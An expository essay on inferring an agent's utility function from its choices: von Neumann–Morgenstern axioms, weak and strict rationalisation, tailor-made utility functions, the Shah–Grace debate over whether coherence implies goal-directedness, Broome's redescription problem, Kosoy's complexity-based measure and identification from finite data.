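# Recovering an agent's utility function from its behaviour: identifiability and coherence conditions

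## Choices, utility functions and experiments

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent could bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so economists, decision theorists and computer scientists try to infer them from the agent's behaviour. Suppose Alice offers Bob an apple or a banana, and he takes the apple. She also offers him a banana or a cherry, and he takes the banana. Alice would like to conclude that Bob values apples most and cherries least, and to know by how much.

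Alice faces an inverse problem. Decision theory usually starts from an agent's values and works out the best choice, whereas Alice starts from Bob's choices and tries to infer his values. She may find that a great many utility functions explain what Bob does, or that no interesting one does. Which happens depends partly on Bob and partly on what Alice can offer him. Economists call this problem revealed preference and usually study it with data on what people buy at different prices. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent moves through an environment and the observer tries to infer which rewards it is pursuing.

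### From preferences to numbers

A preference relation records, for any two options, whether the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. If Bob ranks the apple at least as high as the banana but not the reverse, he strictly prefers the apple. If he ranks each at least as high as the other, he is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the conditions under which numbers can represent such a ranking. For a finite list of options, Bob only needs to be able to compare any two of them and to have transitive preferences, meaning that if he ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, he ranks A at least as high as C. Any assignment of numbers that preserves his ranking is an ordinal utility function. If he prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the cherry, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent his ranking, and so do 100, 0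 and −8.

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices can reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If they were right, Alice's question about how much has no answer. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the solution to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty carry more information than choices between sure things. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

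Their device is the lottery, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Suppose Bob's utilities for apple, banana and cherry are either 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. Both assignments put the fruits in the same order, so Alice can't tell which is right by offering him one fruit against another. She can tell by offering him a banana against a coin flip between an apple and a cherry. The coin flip has expected utility 5 under both assignments, so Bob does better to choose the banana if its utility is 9 and the coin flip if its utility is 1.

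Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what an agent's preferences over lotteries must be like for expected utility to describe them. They considered every lottery over a finite list of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and arrived at conditions that textbooks now usually give as four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
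- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for an improvement.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of some third thing into two lotteries does not change their order.

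The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That function is also unique apart from its unit and its zero. If u fits, then the others that fit are exactly those of the form a·u + b with a greater than 0. Temperature has the same freedom: Celsius and Fahrenheit disagree about where zero is and how big a degree is, but they agree on whether one gap between temperatures is larger than another. (The proof also needs the agent to treat a lottery over lotteries like a single lottery with the same overall odds. Some authors list this as a further axiom.)

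### What the observer can ask

The theorem starts from a complete preference relation, which Alice does not have. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to test language models. It points out that the classical axioms concern an agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison, and that some of them, such as continuity, have no content for a finite collection of options. Anyone who works from observed choices therefore has to say which comparisons are available.

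An experiment here is a choice situation that an observer puts to an agent. The admissible experiments are those the observer is allowed and able to run. For Alice, they might be all choices between two fruits, or between two lotteries over fruit. A psychologist studying a mouse can rearrange the maze, while an economist with a household's shopping records is limited to the prices the shops happened to charge.

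Suppose Bob takes an apple and leaves a banana. Alice might infer that the banana had no higher utility for him than the apple. A utility function weakly rationalises a choice if no other available option had higher utility, and strictly rationalises it if every other available option had lower utility. The important difference is that only weak rationalisation allows the chosen option to tie with another.

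Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), whose *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* is the source of the Alice and Bob example, adopt the weak notion. Their Bob must pick exactly one of two alternatives, so he may have been indifferent and picked at random. This seems the more accurate reading of the evidence but, as they point out, complete indifference then rationalises any behaviour. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is called trivial, and nothing Bob does can count against the hypothesis that his is trivial. Gorno (2019), in *Revealed preference and identification*, also assumes that people select some of their best options but not necessarily all of them, and remarks that this makes recovering preferences much harder.

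A well-known puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais gives a sense of how forgiving the weak notion is. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They also choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise, and here many go for the $2,500. If both preferences are strict, they violate independence and no utility function fits. But write out what the two choices imply on the weak reading:

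0.34·u($2,400) ≥ 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0) ≥ 0.34·u($2,400)

Both hold if the two sides are equal. With u($0) = 0 and u($2,500) = 1, that means u($2,400) = 33/34. An observer who sees only the two choices can't rule out that the person was indifferent both times, but indifference is not a very believable explanation of what people do in Allais' puzzle.

One could instead insist on strict rationalisation, but this amounts to assuming that the agent never faces a tie. The essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* suggests a way to justify this assumption. If the agent randomises whenever two options tie, then an agent that makes the same choice every time has no ties, and strict inequalities follow. This works for agents built to randomise, but it would fail if Bob broke ties by always taking the fruit on the left.

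Bob might also make a mistake, for example because he thinks a real banana is wax. For now, we assume that he knows what his options are and never makes mistakes.

### The feasible set

Each experiment rules out some utility functions. Write K(e) for the set of functions that rationalise the agent's choice in experiment e, and K for the functions that survive every admissible experiment:

K = ⋂ K(e), over all admissible experiments e

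The feasible set is the same intersection, taken over only the choices observed so far. It shrinks to K once the observer has no experiments left to run. The notation follows *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), where an experiment consists of an environment and the agent's complete plan of action in it, and each experiment yields a set of linear inequalities on the rewards. Alice's experiments also yield linear inequalities, on a smaller scale.

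Some of the functions in K differ in ways that no experiment could reveal. Two utility functions are equivalent if the same options are best under both in every admissible experiment. Amin and Singh use a similar notion, with all possible environments as the class of experiments, and show that rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. They regard the difference as a matter of units, like dollars and cents.

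On the weak reading, K always contains the trivial functions. It may also contain many non-trivial functions that are not equivalent to one another, a single class of equivalent non-trivial functions, or no non-trivial functions at all. In the second case, the experiments have identified the agent's utility function. All three cases can arise with just three fruits.

| Bob's choices | Non-trivial functions left, weak reading | Functions left, strict reading |
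|---|---|---|
| apple over banana, banana over cherry, apple over cherry | several non-equivalent kinds | one class |
| apple over banana, banana over apple, apple over cherry | one class | none |
| apple over banana, banana over cherry, cherry over apple | none | none |

Suppose Alice has made only two offers to the orderly Bob in the top row, and he took the apple over the banana and the apple over the cherry. Utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) for apple, banana and cherry both fit these choices, but they disagree about banana versus cherry. Alice offers that pair and Bob takes the banana. K now contains every function with u(apple) ≥ u(banana) ≥ u(cherry). Alice has no pairs left to offer, but she still can't tell (2, 1, 0) from (1, 1, 0), under which Bob doesn't care whether he gets an apple or a banana, or from (1, 0, 0), under which he doesn't care whether he gets a banana or a cherry.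 The strict reading rules out both functions with ties. The remaining functions all rank the fruits in the same order, so they are equivalent as long as Alice can offer only whole fruits. If she can also offer lotteries, (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) are no longer equivalent, but she can tell them apart by finding the odds at which Bob switches from the banana to a lottery between apple and cherry.

On the weak reading, Bob reveals more about his utility function when his choices vary. In the middle row, Alice offers him the apple and the banana twice, and he takes a different one each time, which forces u(apple) = u(banana). When he then takes the apple over the cherry, the only non-trivial functions left rank the apple and banana equally and the cherry below them, such as (1, 1, 0), and these are all equivalent.

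Bob's choices in the bottom row form a cycle. They require u(apple) ≥ u(banana) ≥ u(cherry) ≥ u(apple), which holds only if all three utilities are equal.

Observed choices can never remove the trivial functions from K, so researchers have to handle them by adding an assumption that the choices can't supply. Amin and Singh require a method to recover the agent's rewards, up to equivalence, only when those rewards are not constant, and they accept any answer when they are. They reason that an agent with constant rewards may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with non-constant rewards, so a method guaranteed to detect constant rewards would get some of the other agents wrong. Consumer theory usually admits only utility functions that increase with the quantity of goods, which excludes constant functions. Under that restriction, according to a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and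 Quah (2024), purchases fit a continuous utility function exactly when they contain no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict step in it.

### Coherent and merely locally coherent agents

An agent is coherent if a single non-trivial utility function at least weakly rationalises its choices in all admissible experiments. The orderly Bob is coherent, even though Alice can't determine his utilities, and so is the Bob who wavers between apple and banana.

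Often an observer can check only a few choices at a time. An agent is locally coherent up to a given size if every group of its choices up to that size can be rationalised by a non-trivial utility function, which may differ between groups. It is merely locally coherent if it passes all these tests but no non-trivial function rationalises all its choices together. Bob, whose choices are circular, is merely locally coherent for groups of two. With utilities listed in the order apple, banana, cherry, his choices of apple over banana and banana over cherry fit (2, 1, 0), banana over cherry and cherry over apple fit (0, 2, 1), and cherry over apple and apple over banana fit (1, 0, 2). No non-trivial function rationalises all three choices. An agent with a longer cycle would pass tests on larger groups.

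*Coherence of Caches and Agents* uses "coherence" in a different sense, for local conditions that guarantee a large-scale property if they hold everywhere. Its simplest example is a stored table of Fibonacci numbers. If the table starts correctly and every later entry is the sum of the two before it, the whole table is right. These small checks suffice because they all apply to the same stored numbers. Alice, by contrast, checks for each small group of choices only whether some utility function fits it, and the function need not be the same for every group.

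Whether Bob is coherent also depends on which experiments are admissible. If we exclude the choice between a cherry and an apple, the circular Bob becomes coherent without any change in his dispositions, because (2, 1, 0) fits the two remaining choices.

The list of outcomes matters just as much. Suppose Alice adds a date to the list, and Bob takes any of the other fruits over it. A function that gives 1 to apple, banana and cherry and 0 to the date is non-trivial and weakly rationalises all his choices, including the cycle, so he now counts as coherent. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes the same point about an agent that cycles from cookie to carrot to pizza. The cycle forces those three values to be equal but leaves other values free, and flattening the whole function takes many cycles among many things. This is arguably a weakness in the definition, and a reason to check how much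 of K is flat as well as whether it contains anything non-trivial.

Alice could also describe the outcomes more finely. If an apple taken in place of a banana is a different outcome from an apple passed over for a cherry, then Bob's three choices have no outcomes in common and no longer form a cycle. Such a redescription can be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher John Broome holds that the description of an option ought to include the alternatives if they affect how the agent sees it. But if there is no limit on how finely outcomes may be described, some utility function will fit any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour fits an agent whose utility function rates that history above all others.

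## Utility functions that fit any behaviour

If some utility function fits whatever an agent might do, we learn nothing about its behaviour from being told that it maximises one. A trivial function that values every option equally fits any behaviour on the weak reading, where no alternative may be better than what the agent does. Even on the strict reading, where every alternative must be worse, a function fits if it is constructed to give the highest value to whatever the agent does and less to everything else.

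The trivial functions stay in K however many experiments Alice runs. She could rule them out by assuming that Bob's utilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, since the probability that any two are exactly equal would then be zero. This helps only when Bob's choices are consistent and other functions fit them too. When his choices are circular, only trivial functions fit, and an observer who gives those zero probability has no hypothesis left.

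### Building a function around a policy

Tailor-made functions take a little more work. Suppose Alice knows an agent's whole policy π, which gives its action after every history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. She can define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent receives 1, the maximum, at each step where it follows π, and 0 at each step where it departs from π.

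The function needs repair if the agent's actions affect how long the agent lasts. Suppose a robot twitches at every step, and twitching on the first step shortens its working life from ten steps to three. Twitching throughout scores 3, but keeping still on the first step and twitching afterwards scores 9, so the robot's actual behaviour doesn't maximise the function Alice built for it. She can fix this by giving 0 to every step after the first departure from π. Keeping still on the first step then scores 0, and the robot's actual behaviour is best again.

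### Shah's argument and the replies to it

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, used this construction in 2018 against an inference about advanced AI. Coherence arguments show that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility can lose things it values and get nothing in return. An agent much more capable than humans would presumably not make such mistakes where humans could see them coming, so it should look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Many people concluded that it would also pursue goals, and that this would be dangerous if the goals were even slightly wrong. Shah accepts that a capable agent will look like a maximiser but denies that anything follows about goals:

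1. For any policy, there is a utility function over histories that the policy maximises.
2. So the statement that an agent maximises expected utility excludes no behaviour.
3. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
4. So an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed.

The main example for premise 3 is the twitching robot, whose motors are driven by a random number generator. It is hard to see the robot as having any preferences, and nobody can exploit it by offering it a series of bad trades, yet some utility function assigns 1 to each of its twitches. An agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A" is another example. Shah leaves "goal-directed" to intuition, so someone could reject the premise by counting twitching as the robot's goal, but they would then have to call all behaviour goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed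 behavior*, avoids this dispute about words by adding a step to the argument, which is that not all behaviour threatens humanity, so no property that all behaviour shares can imply a threat.

Premise 1 does not make von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem worthless, because most of their axioms concern lotteries. But if the world is deterministic and the outcomes are entire histories, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking. An agent lives through only one history, so Alice can always rank that history first.

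Shah still thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and that an agent with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple. These are empirical claims about how agents come about, and they don't follow from the axioms.

Richard Ngo, who broadly agrees with Shah, attributes the problem to a mismatch between the theorem and the behaviour people apply it to. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment over mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas an observer sees actions spread over time. For example, a traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has cyclic preferences and has wasted $150 if the outcomes are cities, but may simply enjoy a round trip if the outcomes are whole journeys.

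Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but thinks coherence arguments still matter, because they could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An agent also isn't coherent just because an outsider can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. The agent may have its own preferences, somewhere in the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and these may conflict.

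Grace's example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. A utility function that values saying yes to offers fits all three steps. But if the assistant actually cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, and its behaviour will then change too. Grace expects that such corrections would tend to make an agent less wasteful, and so better at pursuing what it already roughly wanted, and would rarely turn it into a twitching robot.

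The strength of this pressure is unclear. According to AI Impacts, an agent reforms itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Grace notes that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, still give inconsistent answers to Allais' puzzle.

This seems a good reply to anyone who expects twitching robots to be as common as purposeful ones, but it doesn't solve Alice's problem. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a contented couple inside and one with a couple who can't agree where to go. They look the same until the second couple settles the argument and drives off. But a utility function can be tailored to fit an hour of sitting still followed by a drive as easily as to fit sitting still, so Alice would have to look inside the car to use the difference between the couples.

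### Broome's traveller

Philosophers met the same difficulty earlier. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs an argument from John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods* about a traveller called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home.

His preferences look cyclic, but Maurice has an explanation. If he stays home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward, and if he stays home when he could have gone to Rome, he doesn't. So there are really two ways of staying home. Write H(Rome) for staying home when the alternative was Rome, and H(mountain) for staying home when it was mountaineering. The following utilities then fit all three choices, even on the strict reading:

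| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| H(Rome) | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| mountaineering | 1 |
| H(mountain) | 0 |

Maurice's explanation is plausible, but the method works without an explanation. If we label each option with the list of alternatives it came from, then assign 1 to each option the agent took and 0 to each it left, no set of choices can violate transitivity, which Broome called the emptiness problem. This is the tailor-made function again, with the list of alternatives in place of the history.

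Decision theorists had also worried about this problem. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint about people who explain Allais' puzzle by distinguishing between winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it. Raiffa wrote that the drawback of this flexibility was that zero was no longer the same as zero.

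Baccelli and Mongin raise a further objection that applies even to sensible redescriptions. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes the middle one of three pieces of cake but, when only the two smaller pieces are on offer, takes the smallest. This violates the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. If we describe each option by the piece the guest takes and the pieces left for others, taking the smallest piece and leaving one is a different option from taking it and leaving two. The two menus then have no options in common, so the guest doesn't break the rule, but the rule doesn't explain the guest's choices either, because it no longer applies to them.

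They want a redescription to do more than this, and they test the regret redescription by combining it with existing theories of how regret affects choice. It is incomplete, because someone who takes the safe option may also regret missing the bigger prize. Once they include this second kind of regret, they can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais' pattern of choices, but not both. That the redescription can fail in this way is perhaps the best evidence that it has real content.

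### Comparisons that nobody can offer

Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, but Alice can offer him only three of them: H(Rome) against Rome, Rome against mountaineering, and mountaineering against H(mountain). She can't offer H(Rome) against mountaineering, because staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is H(mountain). For similar reasons, she can't offer H(Rome) against H(mountain), or Rome against H(mountain).

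This is why transitivity no longer constrains Maurice's choices. To show that his preferences are cyclic, Alice needs comparisons that form a closed loop, but the three she can offer form a chain whose two ends are never compared. Some ranking therefore fits whatever he chooses. Broome calls preferences that choices can reveal "practical", and he argues that without some limit on redescription, rationality doesn't constrain practical preferences at all.

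His proposed limit is to add rational requirements of indifference. A rational agent must value two outcomes equally unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Suppose that looking like a coward is not a good enough reason to distinguish between two evenings at home. Then u(H(Rome)) = u(H(mountain)), and Maurice's choices give

u(H(Rome)) ≥ u(Rome) ≥ u(mountaineering) ≥ u(H(mountain)) = u(H(Rome)).

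All four utilities are equal, so only trivial functions remain and Maurice is incoherent after all. Broome also considers a rule about outcomes themselves, which would count H(Rome) and H(mountain) as one outcome. This rule has the same effect here.

Either rule requires a judgement about which differences matter, and Maurice's choices can't settle that. Broome intended this as an objection to the view, associated with David Hume, that a preference can be irrational only when it doesn't fit with others. Requiring indifference between two evenings at home makes a single preference between them irrational. Mamou thinks the Humean can resist by holding that decision theory assumes a description that captures everything the agent cares about, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate.

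James Dreier would instead ask Maurice whether, given the choice, he would prefer mountaineering or H(Rome), which is staying home when he could have gone to Rome. If he would prefer H(Rome), he really does care about the alternatives, and his preferences are in order. Mamou objects that this tests for only one explanation of his choices. Suppose Mauricette makes the same three choices, but stays home rather than go to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, yet she may prefer mountaineering to either way of staying home.

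Baccelli and Mongin also favour the agent's actual preferences as a guide, but they doubt that asking will always work. The polite guest can probably confirm the explanation about cake, but someone facing Allais' lotteries may not understand the theorist's description of them. Any answer an observer gets by asking also comes from an interview rather than the kind of experiment Alice can run.

### Ruling out ties

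Insisting on strict rationalisation is not enough to restore content without such judgements. It removes the trivial functions but not the tailor-made ones, which give 1 to what the agent does and 0 to the alternatives.

Agents that behave randomly are a partial exception. If the robot sometimes twitches and sometimes keeps still after exactly the same history, no utility function can make both actions uniquely best. But Alice can never observe this, because the same complete history never occurs twice.

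Alice also can't learn from the agent's choices that it never faces a tie. She has to get this assumption from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the agent works.

### Letting only outcomes count

Tailor-made utility functions reward the agent's own acts, so the natural response is to exclude acts from the function's domain. If twitching and keeping still lead to the same outcome, no function of outcomes can favour twitching. A constant function still permits it, though, because it gives every outcome the same utility. Alice therefore needs to exclude ties as well as acts. If utility depends only on which fruit Bob gets, and he never chooses between fruits of equal utility, no function fits his circular choices.

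The restriction excludes some reasonable aims. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a book in every one of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single time can't establish whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. The polite guest cares about how the cake is shared, and someone who keeps a promise may care about keeping it as well as about the results.

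Another problem is deciding when two outcomes are the same. If outcomes are complete states of the world, an agent never returns to one, because by the end of the round trip the traveller is older and has new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later chose between different pairs of states, because both states in the second pair include a memory of refusing. We normally ignore such details, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them. The restriction therefore has an effect only if somebody decides which features matter and defines outcomes coarsely enough to leave out the rest.

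Knowledge of an agent's origins can help with this decision. Grace points out that designers and selection processes may favour coherence, as may the agent itself. If developers train a system by grading the results it brings about, they have some reason to expect it to care about results, and about the features of those results that affected the grade. This inference may well be sound, but it relies on facts about the training as well as the system's behaviour.

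### Requiring a simple function

The remaining remedy is to allow utility functions over anything, including the agent's own acts, but to reject contrived ones. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that every object perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But it argues that if something is worth modelling as a maximiser, its behaviour will look goal-directed, at least to the modeller. A tailor-made function is a poor model because the modeller has to know what the agent will do before writing the function down.

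Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to make this precise by requiring the agent's policy to be much more complex than its goal, with a measure of complexity that counts computation as well as program length. Program length alone is not enough, because "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is a short description of the policy once we have the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy defines the complexity C of a policy or utility function as a weighted sum of five terms: the length of a program that builds a circuit for it, the time and memory that the program uses, and the time and memory that the finished circuit uses. The times enter as logarithms, so a search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds roughly as much to C as writing down n bits in advance.

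An agent also needs beliefs about its environment, which Kosoy represents by a prior ζ, a probability distribution over possible environments. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π if ζ is right. ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives more weight to simpler environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. In words, any policy that does at least as well as π must be more complex than the goal and the beliefs together, by a margin of g.

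Now try the tailor-made function. Since π does as well as itself, we can put π in place of π′, which gives

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

A tailor-made U contains a copy of π, so C(U) is about as large as C(π), and g is at most about zero. The constant function doesn't give a higher g, because under it every policy does equally well, including the simplest. Alice can't get around this by choosing strange beliefs for the robot either. Its twitching would be optimal if it were certain that keeping still leads to disaster, but D is infinite for any prior that assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under ζ₀.

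Of the three remedies, this one comes closest to what people mean when they call behaviour goal-directed. But it depends on choices that the agent's behaviour doesn't settle. Someone has to decide how much to penalise program length, time and memory, and which programming language to use. In a language with a single symbol for "whatever this robot does", the tailor-made function is very short. Kosoy's answer is that changing the language shifts g by no more than a fixed amount, because a program can translate one language into the other. This is reassuring if g is enormous, but for a modest agent with a modest g, the fixed amount may be larger than g itself.

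The standard prior raises a similar issue. Kosoy contrasts the definition with an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by the reward it gets across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The choice of language can completely change that measure's results. In some languages, the highest-scoring agent repeats one action forever because any other might lead to a state it can't escape. Kosoy's definition allows the agent a prior other than ζ₀, with a penalty, so the choice of ζ₀ matters less. But the definition still favours simple environments and simple goals, so an agent that pursued a very complicated goal by straightforward means would get a low score.

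A high score doesn't identify the goal either, since the definition only requires that some suitable U and ζ exist. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent policies have nearly unique goals, meaning that if two goals both justify a high score for the same policy, the best policy for one is almost the best for the other. Kosoy later said that the formal version of this conjecture is probably false, though another version might hold. Even if one does, different utility functions could still make the same behaviour optimal.

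## What a full set of choices reveals

Suppose Alice has decided what counts as an outcome, and Bob's choices fit some non-trivial utility function of those outcomes. How much she can learn about the function depends on which options she can offer him.

### Choices among sure things

As long as Alice can offer only whole fruits, any utilities that rank the fruits as Bob does will fit his choices. If his utilities for apple, banana and cherry are 10, 9 and 0, their squares, 100, 81 and 0, fit just as well. So do the results of applying any other increasing function, meaning one that gives larger outputs for larger inputs.

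Conversely, if u and v put the outcomes in the same order, with the same ties, then an increasing function turns u into v. It maps each value of u to the value that v gives the same outcome. So Alice can conclude that Bob prefers bananas to cherries, but not that this preference is stronger than his preference for apples over bananas.

### The standard gamble

Lotteries rule out most of these transformations. Assume that Bob's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Alice can then measure his utility for a banana as follows:

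1. She finds his best and worst outcomes, the apple and the cherry, and sets u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0.
2. She offers him the banana against a lottery that yields the apple with probability p and the cherry otherwise. This is the standard gamble.
3. She looks for the p at which he is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that there is one, and there is only one because Bob always prefers a better chance of the apple.

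The lottery has expected utility p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p, so u(banana) = p.

Alice can't observe indifference directly, but she can narrow down the probability at which Bob is indifferent. If Bob takes the banana when p is 50%, 75% and 87.5%, and the lottery when p is 93.75%, then u(banana) lies between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each further offer halves the range, and after ten offers in total it is less than 0.001 wide. Suppose the range narrows to around 0.9.

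Now let v be any other function whose expected values fit Bob's preferences. Since he is indifferent between the banana and a 90% chance of the apple,

v(banana) = 0.9·v(apple) + 0.1·v(cherry) = v(cherry) + 0.9·(v(apple) − v(cherry)).

If a is v(apple) − v(cherry) and b is v(cherry), then v(apple) = a + b, v(banana) = 0.9a + b and v(cherry) = b, so v = a·u + b. Here a is positive because Bob prefers the apple to the cherry. With more fruits, the same argument applies to each one between the best and the worst.

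Every function a·u + b with a > 0 also fits Bob's choices. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so replacing u with a·u + b changes the lottery's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, which keeps the lotteries in the same order. Squaring u can change the order. Bob's utilities would become 1, 0.81 and 0, so an 85% chance of the apple would have a higher expected utility than the banana, but Bob chooses the banana.

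Lotteries also let Alice rule out ties that the weak reading allows. The function (1, 1, 0) fits Bob's choices between whole fruits, but it implies that he should take the banana over any lottery that might leave him with a cherry. When he takes a 95% chance of the apple instead, Alice can discard that function. Constant functions, where a = 0, still fit, as they always do on the weak reading. But the remaining non-constant functions are all equivalent, so Bob's utility function is identified.

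### What the unit and the zero mean

The number b sets the zero of the scale. Changing it adds the same amount to the value of every lottery, so no choice can reveal b. Alice gave the cherry a utility of 0, but this doesn't mean cherries are worthless to Bob. The number a sets the unit, and changing it multiplies every difference in value by the same factor.

A statement about these utilities describes Bob's preferences only if it doesn't depend on a and b. With a = 100 and b = 900, his utilities for apple, banana and cherry are 1000, 990 and 900. A banana is worth 90% as much as an apple on Alice's original scale and 99% as much on this one, so neither percentage describes his preferences. But on both scales, the difference in utility between cherry and banana is nine times the difference between banana and apple.

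Even this ratio describes the odds Bob accepts, which may not match how much he enjoys the fruit. Someone who enjoyed a banana only half as much as an apple but disliked risk might make the same choices.

The choice of unit matters most when Alice compares two people. Suppose she measures Carol's utilities in the same way and gets 1 for an apple, 0.4 for a banana and 0 for a cherry. She has one apple and one banana to share between Bob and Carol, and wants to maximise their total utility.

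| Who gets what | Total, both on a scale from 0 to 1 | Total, Bob on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carol the apple, Bob the banana | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Bob the apple, Carol the banana | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 |

The best division depends on the unit Alice uses for Bob's utility, but Bob makes the same choices whichever unit she uses. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 means deciding that the distance from worst to best counts equally for each person. There may be ethical reasons to decide this, but the choices that Bob and Carol make for themselves don't provide any.

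### When finite data are not enough

Alice needed few questions because she assumed that Bob maximises expected utility, so she had only one number to find. Chambers and colleagues study an observer who assumes less. Their Alice offers Bob pairs of options from a set that may be infinite, such as all amounts of juice between 0 and 1 litre. Over time, the options she uses come arbitrarily close to every option in the set, and she offers every pair of the options she uses. At each stage, she picks any preference that weakly rationalises Bob's choices so far, from a class she considers possible. They ask whether her picks approach Bob's actual preference. Roughly, this means that whenever Bob strictly prefers one option to another, from some stage on all her picks agree with him about that pair and about pairs very close to it.

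A utility function can fit every choice an agent has made and still misrank an option the agent was never offered. Suppose Bob always prefers more juice, and Alice offers him many different amounts but never exactly 0. Take a utility function that falls in a straight line from 1 at 0 litres to 0 at 1/k of a litre, then rises to 1 at a full litre. After any finite number of offers, we can choose k large enough that 1/k is less than the smallest amount Alice has offered. All her offers then lie on the rising part of the function, so it fits all Bob's choices, even on the strict reading. Yet it assigns 0 litres the same utility as a full litre. If Alice then offers smaller amounts, we can choose a larger k to fit those choices too.

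Alice could rule out this rival by offering Bob a choice between nothing and something. But whatever Bob prefers and whatever Alice offers, there is a sequence of preferences, each fitting all his choices so far, that approaches complete indifference as the choices accumulate. This is because a utility function only has to match Bob's choices at the finitely many amounts he has seen. Between those amounts it can rise and fall so often that, close to any two amounts, there are pairs it ranks one way and pairs it ranks the other.

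*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with infinite data. If Alice knew how Bob ranks every fraction of a litre strictly between 0 and 1, and knew that his preference was continuous, she could work out the rest, including that he likes a full litre at least as much as none. But any finite number of these comparisons would still fit some badly wrong continuous preference that ranks 0 strictly above 1.

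### Local strictness

To fix this, Alice has to restrict the preferences she considers. Chambers and colleagues mainly use a restriction called local strictness. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Ties are allowed, but some slight change to the options must break them. Complete indifference is not locally strict because no change to the options breaks its ties.

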